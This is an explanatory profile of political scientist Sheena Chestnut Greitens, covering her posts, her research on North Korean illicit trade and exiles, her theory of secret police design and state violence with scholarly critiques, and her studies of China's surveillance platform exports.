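# Sheena Chestnut Greitens: career and research on coercion, China and surveillance

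## Who is Sheena Chestnut Greitens, and what posts has she held?

Sheena Chestnut Greitens is an American political scientist who studies how authoritarian governments police their own people and how their fear of losing power shapes what they do abroad. She is an associate professor at the University of Texas at Austin's Lyndon B. Johnson (LBJ) School of Public Affairs and directs the university's Asia Policy Program. Since 2024 she has been editor in chief of the *Texas National Security Review*, an academic journal on strategy and security. Her 2016 book on secret police covers Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. Her earliest research and a 2023 book cover North Korea, and much of her recent writing is about China.

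Throughout her work, Greitens examines how rulers use security forces to stay in power, and how this affects their citizens and other countries. The coercive apparatus consists of the police, intelligence services, internal security forces and military units that a government uses to control its own population. Repression is a state's use of violence, detention, surveillance or threats to deter or punish opposition. Secret police repress dissidents by jailing them, or merely by letting them know they are being watched.

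In *Evolving Challenges, Enduring Principles* (2024), her first introduction as the journal's editor, Greitens traced these interests to her student years. She was an intern on 11 September 2001, and someone in her office lost a sister at the World Trade Center. The attacks pushed her towards national security. A year later, a study trip to Korea left her puzzled that the Cold War had not ended there and that communism had not fallen everywhere. She wrote that questions from that period about authoritarian violence and how autocracies secure their survival still drive her research.

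### Education and university posts

Greitens took a BA with honours at Stanford, an MPhil at Oxford on a Marshall Scholarship (British government funding for Americans to study in Britain) and a PhD at Harvard, according to the Asia Policy Program's profile, *Sheena Chestnut Greitens*. At a talk in Washington in April 2014, her host mentioned earlier positions on the State Department's policy planning staff and at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, according to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *Illicit Economic Activities of the North Korean Government* (2014).

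Her first long academic post was at the University of Missouri, where she was assistant professor of political science from 2015 to 2020 and founding co-director of the Institute for Korean Studies. A host in 2014 introduced her as both an assistant professor there and an Academy Scholar at Harvard, so she may have accepted the Missouri job and deferred it for the Harvard fellowship. As First Lady of Missouri in 2017 and 2018, she co-led state trade missions to South Korea and China. She also ran an interagency initiative that led to changes in state law and policy on foster care, adoption and child abuse prevention.

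In August 2020 she moved to the LBJ School as an associate professor, with a faculty fellowship at the Clements Center for National Security, a research centre on the same campus. The professorship is her main job, and she was still an associate professor in September 2026.

Greitens is the founding director of the Asia Policy Program, which was set up a year after she arrived. It is a joint program of the Clements Center and the Strauss Center for International Security and Law, another of the university's research centres. The Strauss Center's *Strauss and Clements Announce the Launch of the Asia Policy Program* (2021) dates the launch to 24 September 2021. The program brings together people who mostly work elsewhere in the university. According to its *About APP* page, its faculty affiliates teach courses on Asia across many schools and departments. The program itself runs talks by scholars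 and policymakers. It also takes on early-career researchers, and its news page for August 2026 announced three new postdoctoral affiliates. Both parent centres work on national security, and the program likewise emphasises questions about the Indo-Pacific that matter to American policy.

### Affiliations, the Army War College and the journal

Greitens has also held several part-time affiliations with research institutes, most of them "nonresident", meaning she kept her university job. The longest was probably at Brookings, where she was a nonresident senior fellow in the Center for East Asia Policy Studies and published a paper on China's surveillance exports. Her dates there are usually given as 2016 to 2021, but the 2014 transcript already gives her that title, so the start date is wrong or refers to a renewal. Brookings' page, *Sheena Chestnut Greitens*, now lists her as a former expert.

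Around 2020, Greitens was also an adjunct fellow in the Korea programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and a member of a forum on digital freedom at the Center for a New American Security, according to the latter's profile, *Dr. Sheena Chestnut Greitens*. In 2023–24 she was a Jeane Kirkpatrick fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank. A Wilson China Fellowship, from the Wilson Center in Washington, supported an essay on surveillance technology. She had earlier held a fellowship from the United States Institute of Peace. The Trump administration shut down both the institute and the Wilson Center, among other institutions, in its first hundred days, as she noted in *When Conventional Wisdom Fails* (2025).

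Greitens is a nonresident scholar in the Asia Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which has published her papers on Chinese policing abroad. She is also a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). She has testified to Congress and is finishing a third book, on internal security and Chinese grand strategy.

She took leave from Texas to research Indo-Pacific security at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers. The college's staff page, *Dr. Sheena Chestnut Greitens*, lists her in its China Landpower Studies Center. Her profiles give different dates for the leave. The Clements Center's profile, *Sheena Chestnut Greitens*, gives 2023–24, while the profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego gives 2023 to 2025. Undated pages from the Asia Policy Program and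 the LBJ School of Public Affairs describe her as "currently on leave".

The latest dated statement is her author's note to *On War and Politics* (2026), an introduction to the journal's September 2026 issue. It lists her as "concurrently" a visiting faculty member at the college, alongside her Texas posts, and does not mention leave, so the visiting appointment was still running then. It is less clear whether she had returned to full duties in Texas, because her author's note in autumn 2024 also used "concurrently", when she was still on leave according to the San Diego dates.

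Greitens was announced as the journal's editor-in-chief on 8 August 2024, succeeding Will Inboden. The Asia Policy Program's *Announcing Sheena Chestnut Greitens as the Editor-in-Chief* (2024) describes the job as setting the journal's direction, maintaining its quality and identifying research areas it should cover. At that point the university ran the journal in partnership with War on the Rocks, a Washington-based national security outlet. The Strauss and Clements Centers, directed by Klein and Maguire, now administer it jointly, with money from the University of Texas System (Klein and Maguire, *The Changing Face of War*, 2026). The University of Texas Press has printed and distributed the journal since January 2025, and every article remains free to read online.

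In her first introduction, Greitens said she had no preferred research method as long as the method suited the question, but she wanted authors to write for readers outside their speciality and explain why their findings matter for policy. She also defended writing about particular countries and leaders. Many political scientists leave out proper nouns to look for general patterns, and she accepted that this has its place in some work, "including my own", but she argued that strategists have to deal with specific cases, so the journal does too.

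### Research on North Korea

Greitens first studied how North Korea earns money. Her Stanford honours thesis, *The "Sopranos State"?* (2005), which she wrote as Sheena Chestnut, examined the state's part in drug trafficking and in the counterfeiting of US banknotes, cigarettes and medicines. *Illicit Activity and Proliferation* (2007), an article in the journal *International Security*, extended this work. North Korea's smuggling networks brought the regime much-needed foreign currency, but its control over them had weakened over time. Greitens argued that the country therefore had both the means and the motive to export nuclear material, and that a sale might happen without the leadership's approval. Threats of retaliation are less likely to deter smugglers outside the government's control than a government that controls what leaves the country, which is one reason she wanted police work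 against smuggling to become part of the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

Seven years later she returned to the question with more evidence in *Illicit*, a 2014 report for the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, an American research organisation. At the report's launch at the Brookings Institution, she explained that the research drew on a dataset of seizures linked to North Korea and a large set of interviews with people who had left the country. The dataset recorded the place, product, size of the haul and nationality of the people caught in each incident. Because the interviews were not used to build the dataset, agreement between the two made the findings more credible. Together they pointed to three periods.

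| Period | What North Korea did | Where | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s to mid-1990s | Officials moved and sold goods that others had made | Worldwide, wherever it had diplomatic and trade ties | Mostly elites stationed abroad |
| Mid-1990s to mid-2000s | Large-scale production, with distribution left to criminal groups | Partly worldwide, increasingly within Asia | Elites and organised crime |
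| From about 2005 | Private and semi-private production alongside the state's | The Korean Peninsula and north-eastern China | Many ordinary North Koreans and Korean-Chinese |

North Korea made each shift in response to a crackdown by foreign police or banks. The shift after 2005 also had a domestic cause. The state's food distribution system had broken down in the 1990s, people had turned to black markets to survive, and some of that trade was in drugs. More of the country's hard currency now reached citizens first, so the regime had to extract it from them, for instance by selling mobile phones and phone plans. Greitens saw the regime's growing dependence on private trade as a weakness, though she warned against overstating it.

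She cautioned that seizure records depend on where police look and what they choose to make public, as well as on what smugglers do. After 2005 there was little public evidence of counterfeit dollars or of large drug shipments clearly run by the state. The regime had either stopped or become better at hiding its involvement. Some testimony suggested that it had not stopped, but she declined to choose between the two explanations. The interviews only partly solve this problem, because people who escaped through China are likely to know the border trade best. Both the records and the interviews could therefore make the business look more local and more private than it was.

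Those escapees became the subject of her second book, *Politics of the North Korean Diaspora* (2023), a short volume from Cambridge University Press. Greitens argues that the kind of government people have fled shapes their politics in exile. A dictatorship has reason to fear critics who get out, because it cannot arrest them and they can speak to foreign governments and the press. She writes that North Korea's government tries to stop people from leaving, discredits those who have left, and tries to frighten exiles out of political activity. Its methods include propaganda featuring defectors who have gone back, efforts to cut exiles off from people still in the country, and threats of violence up to assassination.

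To make the argument, she had to define the group in an unusual way. Both Koreas regard the peninsula as the home of a single nation, so in their view a North Korean who settles in Seoul has not joined a diaspora. Greitens instead includes anyone who has left territory under Pyongyang's control, except the diplomats and workers the state posts abroad. She calls the resulting diaspora "T-shaped", with a deep concentration in South Korea and a thin spread everywhere else. By June 2023 an estimated 33,981 defectors had entered South Korea. UN refugee agency figures for 1990 to 2020 show North Koreans with refugee or asylum status in 25 countries, including Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States.

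The figure for South Korea is fairly reliable, but the global figure is weak, and she treats it as a lower bound. China, Japan and South Korea all avoid calling North Koreans refugees. The UN agency declines to rule on their cases in South-East Asia, where doing so would require it to take a position on which Korea is responsible for them. Many asylum claims in Europe fail. The agency also dropped 14 countries from its records sometime after 2017, for reasons she could not establish.

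Greitens also finds in the book that many exiles have taken up the norms of the democracies where they settled, especially the expectation that citizens take part in public life, and that a fairly large share of them campaign against the regime they left. They work both within their host countries and with exiles elsewhere. Part of her evidence is a survey of North Koreans in the United States, described in an appendix. People who risk their lives to leave a dictatorship may have held different political views from their neighbours to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much the new country changed them.

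It is also hard to know how well the findings apply to other exile groups. The T shape owes a good deal to the division of Korea and to disputes over whether North Koreans count as South Korean citizens, and few other exile groups have a rival state next door that claims them as its own. The account of how Pyongyang treats its exiles is more likely to apply elsewhere, since other dictatorships have the same reason to fear critics they can't reach.

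## What does Dictators and Their Secret Police argue, and how well does it hold up?

In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Greitens argues that levels of violence under dictatorships depend on how rulers organise the people who carry out the repression. Political scientists had long held that regimes repress harder when they face more opposition, but the record of dictatorships fits this account badly. Eighteen people a year died under Brazil's military junta, compared with 1,280 a year under Argentina's. Opposition grew over time in both the Philippines and Taiwan, but violence rose throughout Ferdinand Marcos's dictatorship in the Philippines, while in Taiwan it was worst in the early years and then fell.

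She also argues that earlier research missed much of what security forces do, because most studies looked at how governments respond to public protest. By the time a crowd gathers, the security forces have already failed to detect or deter the opposition, so those studies leave out the regimes that stop protests before they start.

### How a ruler's fears shape the security forces

A dictator needs security forces strong enough to control the public, but forces that strong can also remove him. In her dissertation, *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (2013), Greitens cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's analysis of 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 68% of them, popular uprisings 11% and foreign intervention 5%.

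Greitens calls the resulting problem the coercive dilemma: a dictator must design his security forces either to prevent coups or to control the public, because a design that suits one task works badly for the other. Measures against coups, known as coup-proofing, push the forces towards two characteristics.

The first is fragmentation, which means that separate security agencies have overlapping jobs, on paper and in practice, and no body has the authority to coordinate them. A country with many agencies still has unitary forces if one agency directs the others and can demand information from them. Fragmentation makes it harder for officers to conspire and keeps any one agency from becoming strong enough to seize power.

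The other is exclusivity, which means only a narrow social group can join or rise in the forces. The relevant group depends on a country's main social division, which was ethnic in Taiwan and regional in South Korea. Rulers expect loyalty from their own group because its members share an interest in the regime's survival. Saddam Hussein did both in Iraq. He ran several rival agencies, one of which, under his son Qusay, consisted of 5,000 members of his own clan.

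To control a restless population, a ruler needs the opposite design. Unitary forces can share information and act together in several cities at once, and inclusive ones have members and informants throughout society. But a unitary force can also act together against the ruler.

In Greitens's account, a dictator chooses between these designs according to the threat he sees as greatest when he takes power, even if he is wrong about it. For about three years he is strong enough to reorganise the agencies. After that their leaders can defend their positions, and he will try a major change only if he gets a strong signal that he prepared for the wrong threat. A ruler who starts out afraid of coups is unlikely to get that signal, because his fragmented, exclusive forces are good at reporting plots but bad at reporting public discontent.

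### How the design of the forces affects violence

In the book's theory chapter, *A theory of coercive institutions and state violence*, Greitens sets out two mechanisms through which the design affects violence. The first is intelligence. Rival agencies keep information from one another, spend time spying on one another and tell the ruler what suits them. Agents from a narrow group also have few contacts among the people they police. Forces that can't identify their opponents will arrest or kill more people who are not opponents.

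The second mechanism is incentives. Agencies competing for a ruler's favour can win it by showing how harsh they are. Agents also face fewer social consequences for brutality towards people outside their own group. Unitary and inclusive forces have less reason to use violence, and they know enough to single out the few people organising against the regime.

By this argument, the rulers most afraid of their people paradoxically kill fewer of them, because they built forces to watch the population and stop opposition early. In such places "citizens relinquish their privacy, but less often forfeit their lives", Greitens said in the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*. Low violence is therefore poor evidence of low repression, since the police may be reaching dissidents before they can organise. This idea also underlies her later work on Chinese surveillance.

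Greitens's staffing figures give a rough sense of the difference. Taiwan had one internal security officer for every 132 people and East Germany one for every 166, or one for every 67 if informants are included. The Philippines in the 1980s had one for every 1,120, and Saddam's Iraq one for every 5,090. These ratios are a crude guide to how closely a state watches its people. The Soviet Union had one officer for every 5,830 people, yet *Secret police organizations and state repression* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2023) says the KGB had the whole of Soviet society under mass surveillance. Greitens warned in her dissertation that the numbers depend on what the officers do.

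### Taiwan before and after 1955

Taiwan is the most useful case because one ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, had both kinds of security force, one after the other. His Nationalist party, the Kuomintang, took over the island from Japan in 1945, while it still governed mainland China. Greitens writes in *Organizing coercion in Taiwan* that until 1949 Chiang worried most about disloyal rivals in his own elite and about regional warlords. At that time, his security forces were fragmented and exclusive.

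These forces did badly in Taiwan. Their agents were cut off from local society and had trouble identifying opponents, so they fell back on public and indiscriminate violence. Resentment between mainlanders and native Taiwanese made the violence worse. The agencies also withheld information from one another and competed, sometimes violently. According to the dissertation, Chiang's forces killed thousands in the early years of the "White Terror", the island's period of political persecution.

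In 1949 the Communists drove the Kuomintang from the mainland, and Chiang retreated to Taiwan. He removed his main rivals early, including some whom the United States viewed favourably, which left him free to concentrate on the population. He had good reason to, since his forces had violently suppressed an uprising on the island in 1947. In the early 1950s he reorganised the security agencies and opened them to a wider part of society. By 1955 a National Security Bureau had authority to coordinate them. The Taiwan Garrison Command, a military body, carried out the president's internal security orders and worked closely with the police and party offices down to the local level.

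Violence fell at about the time Chiang completed these reforms and stayed low until martial law ended in 1987. In the last two decades of authoritarian rule, the state executed almost nobody. In *Coercive institutions and repression in Taiwan*, Greitens attributes the fall to both mechanisms. Agents had better information and could rely on surveillance and selective arrests, and they had less to gain from violence.

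Greitens considers two other explanations for the new design: that Chiang kept what he inherited, or that American influence decided it. But the forces did not resemble the Japanese colonial police or his own agencies on the mainland, and they did not follow American models. Violence may have fallen for a different reason, because a decade of killings and arrests had left few active opponents. That could explain a lull, but it is a weaker explanation for three decades of low violence during which opposition grew.

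### The Philippines, South Korea and three shorter cases

Ferdinand Marcos won the Philippine presidency in 1965 and 1969, could not run for a third term, and declared martial law in September 1972. Greitens argues in *Organizing coercion in the Philippines* that Marcos mainly feared a coup that would replace him with another elite family. The United States preferred unitary forces, especially police, to deal with communist subversion. Marcos instead divided the work among competing military, police and presidential agencies, and chose their personnel by education, ethnicity and family.

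The results were close to what the theory predicts. Agencies shared little intelligence, and bounties and rewards gave their members a material reason to escalate. Greitens's *Coercive institutions and repression in the Philippines* (2016) shows that political arrests, disappearances and extrajudicial killings rose from the mid-1970s, when the data begin, until Marcos fell in 1986. The historian Alfred McCoy put the number of extrajudicial killings under Marcos at 3,257, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Future of Dynastic Rule in the Philippines*.

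South Korea fits the book's argument less well because its rulers also had to prepare for war with North Korea. The United States kept command authority over the South Korean military, and every man had to do national service. Greitens explains in *Organizing coercion in South Korea* (2016) that both limited how far a ruler could divide the army or fill it with his own people. State violence was lower than in the other two countries.

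The two South Korean rulers Greitens studies built different security forces. Park Chung Hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, had rival agencies and favoured some regions over others. The agencies investigated and arrested one another's staff, and in 1979 the head of his own intelligence service assassinated him. His successor, Chun Doo Hwan, worried more about mass protest. His forces were unified, and his riot police included conscripts from all over the country. In *Coercive institutions and repression in South Korea* (2016), Greitens finds that Chun seems to have been less violent on average than Park, although Koreans came to hate Chun's repression far more.

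That finding depends partly on whether one blames Park or Chun for the violence in Kwangju, the city where troops crushed an uprising in May 1980. Greitens treats it as the culmination of Park's harsh policing of the surrounding Chŏlla region, although Park had been dead for seven months and power had passed to Chun. Her choice makes sense if the forces were still organized as Park had left them, but the contrast between the two men is much weaker if Kwangju is counted against Chun.

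Shorter studies of Iraq, East Germany and Chile test whether the pattern holds outside East Asia.

| Regime | Greatest perceived internal threat | Security forces | State violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1945 to early 1950s | Elite rivals and warlords | Fragmented, exclusive | High |
| Taiwan, from 1955 | Popular unrest | Unitary, inclusive | Low |
| Philippines, 1972–86 | Coup | Fragmented, exclusive | Rising |
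| South Korea under Park | Coup | More fragmented, regionally exclusive | Low compared with Taiwan's early years and the Philippines |
| South Korea under Chun | Popular unrest | Unitary, partly inclusive | Apparently lower on average than under Park |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | Coup | Fragmented, exclusive | High |
| East Germany, from the mid-1950s | Popular unrest | Unitary, more inclusive | Reduced |
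| Chile, from 1977 | Popular unrest | Unitary, more inclusive | About 100 deaths a year |

Chile supports the argument less well than the table suggests. Over 1,800 people died in 1973, the year General Augusto Pinochet's junta took power, and Greitens reports in *Extending the argument* (2016) that violence dropped sharply between 1973 and 1977. Yet the book classes Chile's forces as fragmented until 1977, when a single agency took over. Much of the drop therefore seems to have come before the change meant to explain it. Violence may have fallen because the junta had killed, jailed or driven out most of its active opponents in its first months.

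### Can rulers prevent coups by other means?

The book shared two best-book awards in 2017, one from the International Studies Association and one from the American Political Science Association's section on comparative democratization, according to the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *Dictators and their Secret Police*. The dissertation had also won two prizes. Four specialists gave the most searching criticism in Feaver, Brooks and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (2019), which the scholarly network H-Diplo published with a long reply from Greitens. All four admired the book, but several doubted that dictators face as stark a choice as it claims.

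Risa Brooks pointed to Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak prevented coups for three decades by striking a bargain with the military rather than fragmenting his forces. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe kept centralised forces loyal through close party supervision. Jasen Castillo asked why a ruler couldn't fear a coup and a revolt at once, as he thought Hitler and Stalin did. He suspected such a ruler would guard against a coup first, since no regime survives without the obedience of its armed forces, and use terror and ideology to control the public.

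Greitens replied that she had simplified the dilemma for clarity. Rulers commonly face both threats, and they use money and party control as well as organisational design. She claims that, on average, rulers who chiefly fear coups will have more fragmented and exclusive forces than rulers who chiefly fear the public. In the cases she had seen, other methods usually accompanied fragmentation and exclusivity rather than replaced them. She called this an intuition that nobody could yet test properly, because data across countries was lacking.

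This makes the argument easier to defend, but it also makes the dilemma less severe. Taiwan itself suggests a way around it. In Sino-NK's *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (2017), Kevin Luo and Adam Casey note that Chiang put political commissars, party officials who watch over officers, into his security services. He may have been able to rely on unitary forces partly because the party was guarding against a coup. Similarly, Luo and Casey point out that revolutionary regimes do not seem to need fragmented forces to prevent coups.

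Greitens also suggested that rulers may use the alternatives less often because they work less well. But in the same reply, she cited research by Erica De Bruin suggesting that setting armed forces against one another, a common form of fragmentation, is one of the less effective protections against a coup. If so, some dictators accept badly informed and violent police in return for fairly little protection.

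Van Jackson objected that the book leaves out other methods dictators use, such as buying support, spreading national myths and controlling information. A ruler who does these things well may face little unrest to repress, so the theory might explain violence only where such methods have failed. Greitens answered that she concentrated on the two features she expected to affect violence against civilians, and that the effect of others, such as payments to security forces, was less clear. That is a fair reason to narrow a study, but it leaves open how much of Taiwan's calm came from good policing and how much from people having less reason to rebel. Greitens agreed with Jackson's other suggestion, that police with a reputation for catching dissidents deter people from organising at all.

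Brooks questioned the decision to treat soldiers and police alike. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, police everywhere repressed protesters, while armies responded differently in different countries. Greitens said she had wanted to test the distinction and found that it mattered less than she expected. The Philippine Constabulary, for instance, was sometimes a branch of the armed forces and sometimes a police agency.

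### Does the fear come before the design?

The theory requires a ruler's fear of coups to shape the design of his forces. Brooks worried that the causation could also run the other way. A ruler who has found a reliable way to control unitary forces will feel safe from coups. A researcher who then sees unitary forces and a low fear of coups will count the case as support for the theory, even though the ruler feels safe because of the forces. Greitens reduces this problem by focusing on what rulers believed when they took power, but that helps less when a ruler inherits forces that already work.

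Joseph Wright identified a timing problem in the Philippine case. A main piece of evidence that Marcos feared a coup is a diary entry from April 1972, but he had begun to make the top of the security forces more exclusive before that year, and he created several new security organisations in 1971. Greitens replied that Marcos was then an elected president with different tools from those he had under martial law. She added that her theory expects coup-proofing to feed a ruler's fear of coups. Her second point does more to explain why his fear lasted than how it began. Marcos may well have been afraid before he wrote about it, and the forces he ran under martial law took shape after the entry, but the published exchange doesn't settle whether his fear came before the earlier changes.

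Wright's broader complaint was that the book's security forces never fight back. Officers who see their power shrinking may stage the very coup the ruler fears, so a careful dictator should reorganise them when the risk of a coup is low. Wright cited research by Jun Koga Sudduth that found this pattern. Greitens saw less disagreement than Wright did. In her account, dictators reorganise early because they are strong then, and Sudduth also found that purges cluster in the first three years. The two accounts are compatible if rulers reorganise because they fear future coups and do so early because they are strong enough then.

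### Measurement, choice of cases and later research

Wright also thought Greitens interpreted similar facts differently in different countries. She counted Marcos's creation of several security organisations as fragmentation, but counted seven intelligence agencies reporting on a single South Korean university campus under Park as a sign of inclusive forces. Greitens answered that the test is whether somebody coordinates the agencies. The Korean Central Intelligence Agency had authority over all seven, while nobody coordinated the Philippine army, police and presidential guard.

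The rule is clear, but the book's summary table lists Park's South Korea as having no coordinating authority. Both statements can be true if his forces changed during his 18 years in power, but then a single label for the whole period hides that change. Greitens had a stronger answer to another of Wright's examples. Marcos did enlarge the forces at first, but over his rule the number of people per police officer rose from 492 to 1,120, which fits her description of forces with a shrinking presence in society.

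The book's choice of cases is also open to question, because nearly all of its regimes ended fairly peacefully and gave way to stable democracies, whereas most dictatorships that have fallen since 1946 were replaced by new ones. Greitens replied that she needed evidence of what rulers feared, how they organised their forces and how much violence followed, and that such records seldom become available until a country democratises. She drew on rulers' diaries, agency papers, American archives and more than 140 interviews. She also did not see how the way a regime ended could distort evidence about its earlier conduct. But regimes with restrained security forces may be more likely to end peacefully, in which case the book would include too few of the worst regimes.

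The same need for records makes it hard to apply the theory to existing dictatorships. Jackson thought Kim Jong Un was unifying the fragmented forces he inherited from his father, which would make a popular revolt less likely to succeed and a coup somewhat more likely. Greitens tended to agree, but noted that nobody has good evidence of what the Kims fear or reliable figures on violence over time. Alexander Dukalskis warned against inferring a ruler's fears from the violence, since violence can have other causes. Luo and Casey add that Greitens means the theory to explain everyday repression in communist states, not mass campaigns such as China's Cultural Revolution.

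Later research gives some support to the intelligence mechanism. Mehrl and Choulis cite several studies, including two from 2020 and 2021, which found that rulers with better information about their opponents can target them and rely less on indiscriminate violence. It is harder to test whether fear of coups produces fragmented and exclusive forces. That would take comparable records on the security agencies of many dictatorships, and in 2019 Greitens was still preparing proposals to collect them.

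## What has she found about China's surveillance exports?

Greitens's 2016 book argues that a state that watches its people closely can stop opposition early and needs less open violence. This argument applies readily to present-day China. Preventive repression is surveillance, detention or other control meant to stop opposition before it forms or acts. Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici studied a severe case in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), an *International Security* article about Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live.

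In early 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang turned to mass detention and forced ideological re-education, and put more pressure on Uyghurs abroad. Other accounts had stressed causes inside China, such as ethnic unrest, a harder line on minorities and the arrival of a new regional party chief in 2016. Greitens and her co-authors argue that Chinese leaders were also responding to a threat from outside. Between 2014 and 2016, in their account, leaders saw signs of contact between Uyghurs and militant groups in South-East Asia and the Middle East, and came to fear that such groups could gain a following in Xinjiang. The timing is consistent with both this explanation and the domestic ones, and outsiders have little direct evidence of what party leaders believed.

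Policing in the rest of China also focuses on prevention and relies heavily on technology. Greitens describes the system in *The Global Impact of China's Surveillance Technology*, her essay in Denmark and Myers's *2020–21 Wilson China Fellowship* (2021). Between 2008 and 2018, almost all of China's 332 prefecture-level units adopted "grid management", in which local staff and data platforms monitor small areas. When a graduate student in Hunan province tested the local police system in 2018, officers located him in four minutes and fifteen seconds. By then, Chinese companies were selling surveillance systems to police forces around the world.

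### What counts as a surveillance platform?

A surveillance platform combines cameras, police records and other data in a command centre for policing. It can also use facial recognition, number-plate readers and other government databases. Huawei, the largest supplier, sells its version as "Safe City". In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), a paper for Brookings, Greitens did not count cities that had only bought Chinese cameras. Unlike a camera alone, a platform can connect a face or a number plate to a police file.

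She led a team that searched company, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese. They found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese platforms between 2008 and 2019, most of them in the last few years. Other research groups had found fewer. Freedom House discussed 18 countries in 2018, and in 2019 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute covered 43 and the Center for Strategic and International Studies 52. Huawei said in its annual report for 2018 that its systems were in over 700 cities across more than 100 countries and regions.

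Greitens thought the true number lay between the think tanks' figures and Huawei's, since companies have reason to exaggerate their popularity. Huawei declined to give her a list of the countries. The gap is wider than it looks, because Huawei counted only its own customers while she counted those of every Chinese supplier. Her figure measures how widely the platforms have spread rather than how heavily they are used, so a country with one small project counts the same as one with twenty. It stops in 2019, and she warned that it probably missed some adoptions from that year.

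### Why do countries adopt them?

Greitens divides the reasons for these exports into push factors, which come from China's strategy and companies, and pull factors, which come from needs in the adopting country. American critics mostly stressed push factors, while companies and their customers talked about pull factors. Huawei varied its pitch by region, emphasising extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and sustainability in Europe.

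She found support for both. Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt the platforms. A country's level of democracy had little to do with whether it adopted them. Adopters included France and Germany as well as Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia. She kept the full statistical analysis for a book manuscript, so the Brookings paper gives the direction of these associations but not their size.

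In a working paper, *Exporting Authoritarian Social Control*, Greitens and Edward Goldring found that the strongest predictor of receiving Chinese surveillance technology was whether a country had a "strategic partnership" with China, and at what level. Greitens cited the paper in her 2025 testimony to a congressional commission, *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*. The finding makes diplomacy look more important than it did in 2020, but it doesn't show that Beijing imposes the technology. Both governments have to agree to a partnership, and a government that wants Chinese policing tools may also want closer relations for other reasons.

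*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) reached a similarly mixed answer with different data. It covered 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Larger and poorer countries were more likely to receive them, as were countries that already received Chinese aid. After accounting for such differences, the paper found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive a project. That agrees with Greitens on regime type, though the paper did not test the effect of crime.

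Beraja, Kao and colleagues disagree with her on that point in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They collected 1,636 deals in facial recognition and related AI from 2008 to 2021, of which China exported 250 and the United States 215. Because some countries buy more advanced technology of every kind, they compared whether each pair of countries traded in surveillance AI with whether they traded in other advanced technologies, such as robotics. By this measure, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, while American exports showed no such bias.

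Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. Greitens looked at which countries had a Chinese platform, while Beraja and colleagues looked at whether China's surveillance sales lean towards less democratic countries more than its other high-tech sales do. In Beraja and colleagues' raw figures, autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals with China and mature democracies 1.6, a modest difference. The overall link with democracy can therefore be weak even if surveillance sales lean towards less democratic countries, because that bias may appear only in comparison with China's other trade.

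Their third finding is that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import China's surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in imports of other advanced technologies. In her 2020 Brookings paper, Greitens had noted that platforms could give incumbents an advantage over opponents, but she put more weight on crime as a motive. In her 2025 testimony, she described two kinds of customer for Chinese security assistance in general: authoritarian leaders who want to keep power, and governments that genuinely want safer streets.

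### What happened to Safe Philippines?

Greitens's main example of push and pull working together was a project the Philippines and China agreed on during Xi Jinping's visit to Manila in November 2018. The Philippine interior department wanted 12,000 cameras and a command centre linking the police, the emergency line, the fire service and the prisons. It aimed to cut crime by 15% and speed up responses by 25%. A Chinese state company won the contract, with Huawei supplying equipment, and a loan from the state-owned China Eximbank was to cover 19.11 billion pesos of the 20.31 billion cost, or 94%.

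Philippine senators objected at once. Some feared that China's 2017 intelligence law would force Huawei to hand data to Beijing. According to a Senate press release, Ralph Recto, a senior senator, supported an emergency response system in principle but said the government had approved this one hastily, without consultation or independent appraisal. He also objected to a loan tied to a Chinese supplier. In January 2019 the Senate added provisions to its version of the budget to block payment, according to the Inquirer's *Senate blocks funds for China CCTV project* (2019). The interior secretary promised that only Filipinos would run the system.

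When Greitens published her paper in April 2020, everything was due to be working by 2022. But the two sides did not sign the loan until June 2021, according to *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit for Phase 1*, a record from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending. The loan was for $275.9 million, about 70% of the contract price, and covered 16 local governments instead of the planned 18.

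In May 2022 the department dropped the project. An official blamed late funding and recommended that the incoming government of Ferdinand Marcos Jr. take up the project, Tupas (2022) reported in *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project*. AidData could not establish whether the loan had been cancelled.

Security fears delayed or complicated the project, but the official reason for ending it was money. Counts of adopters based on public announcements can include projects like this one, which had a signed contract, a ceremony and even a loan but did not produce a working system. The Philippines would probably have counted as an adopter anyway, since Huawei had already begun a smaller Safe City project in Bonifacio, a business district of Metro Manila. For other countries, an announcement may be the only evidence.

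### Do the systems reduce crime or strengthen repression?

In 2020 Greitens called rigorous evidence on the effects of these platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent". She also pointed out that a system could both make the streets safer and help the police follow the opposition. For her Wilson fellowship project, *Assessing the Global Impact of Chinese Surveillance Technology*, she planned to examine public safety, human rights, democratic decline and alignment with China. The resulting essay concentrated on crime and democracy, using Kenya and Myanmar as cases.

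Nairobi installed a Huawei system in 2014–15, with a reported 2,000 cameras. Huawei advertised a 46% fall in the regional crime rate. Greitens checked this against annual figures from Kenya's police.

| Year | Crimes recorded in Nairobi | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7,288 | −18% |
| 2015 | 4,383 | −40% |
| 2016 | 4,954 | +13% |
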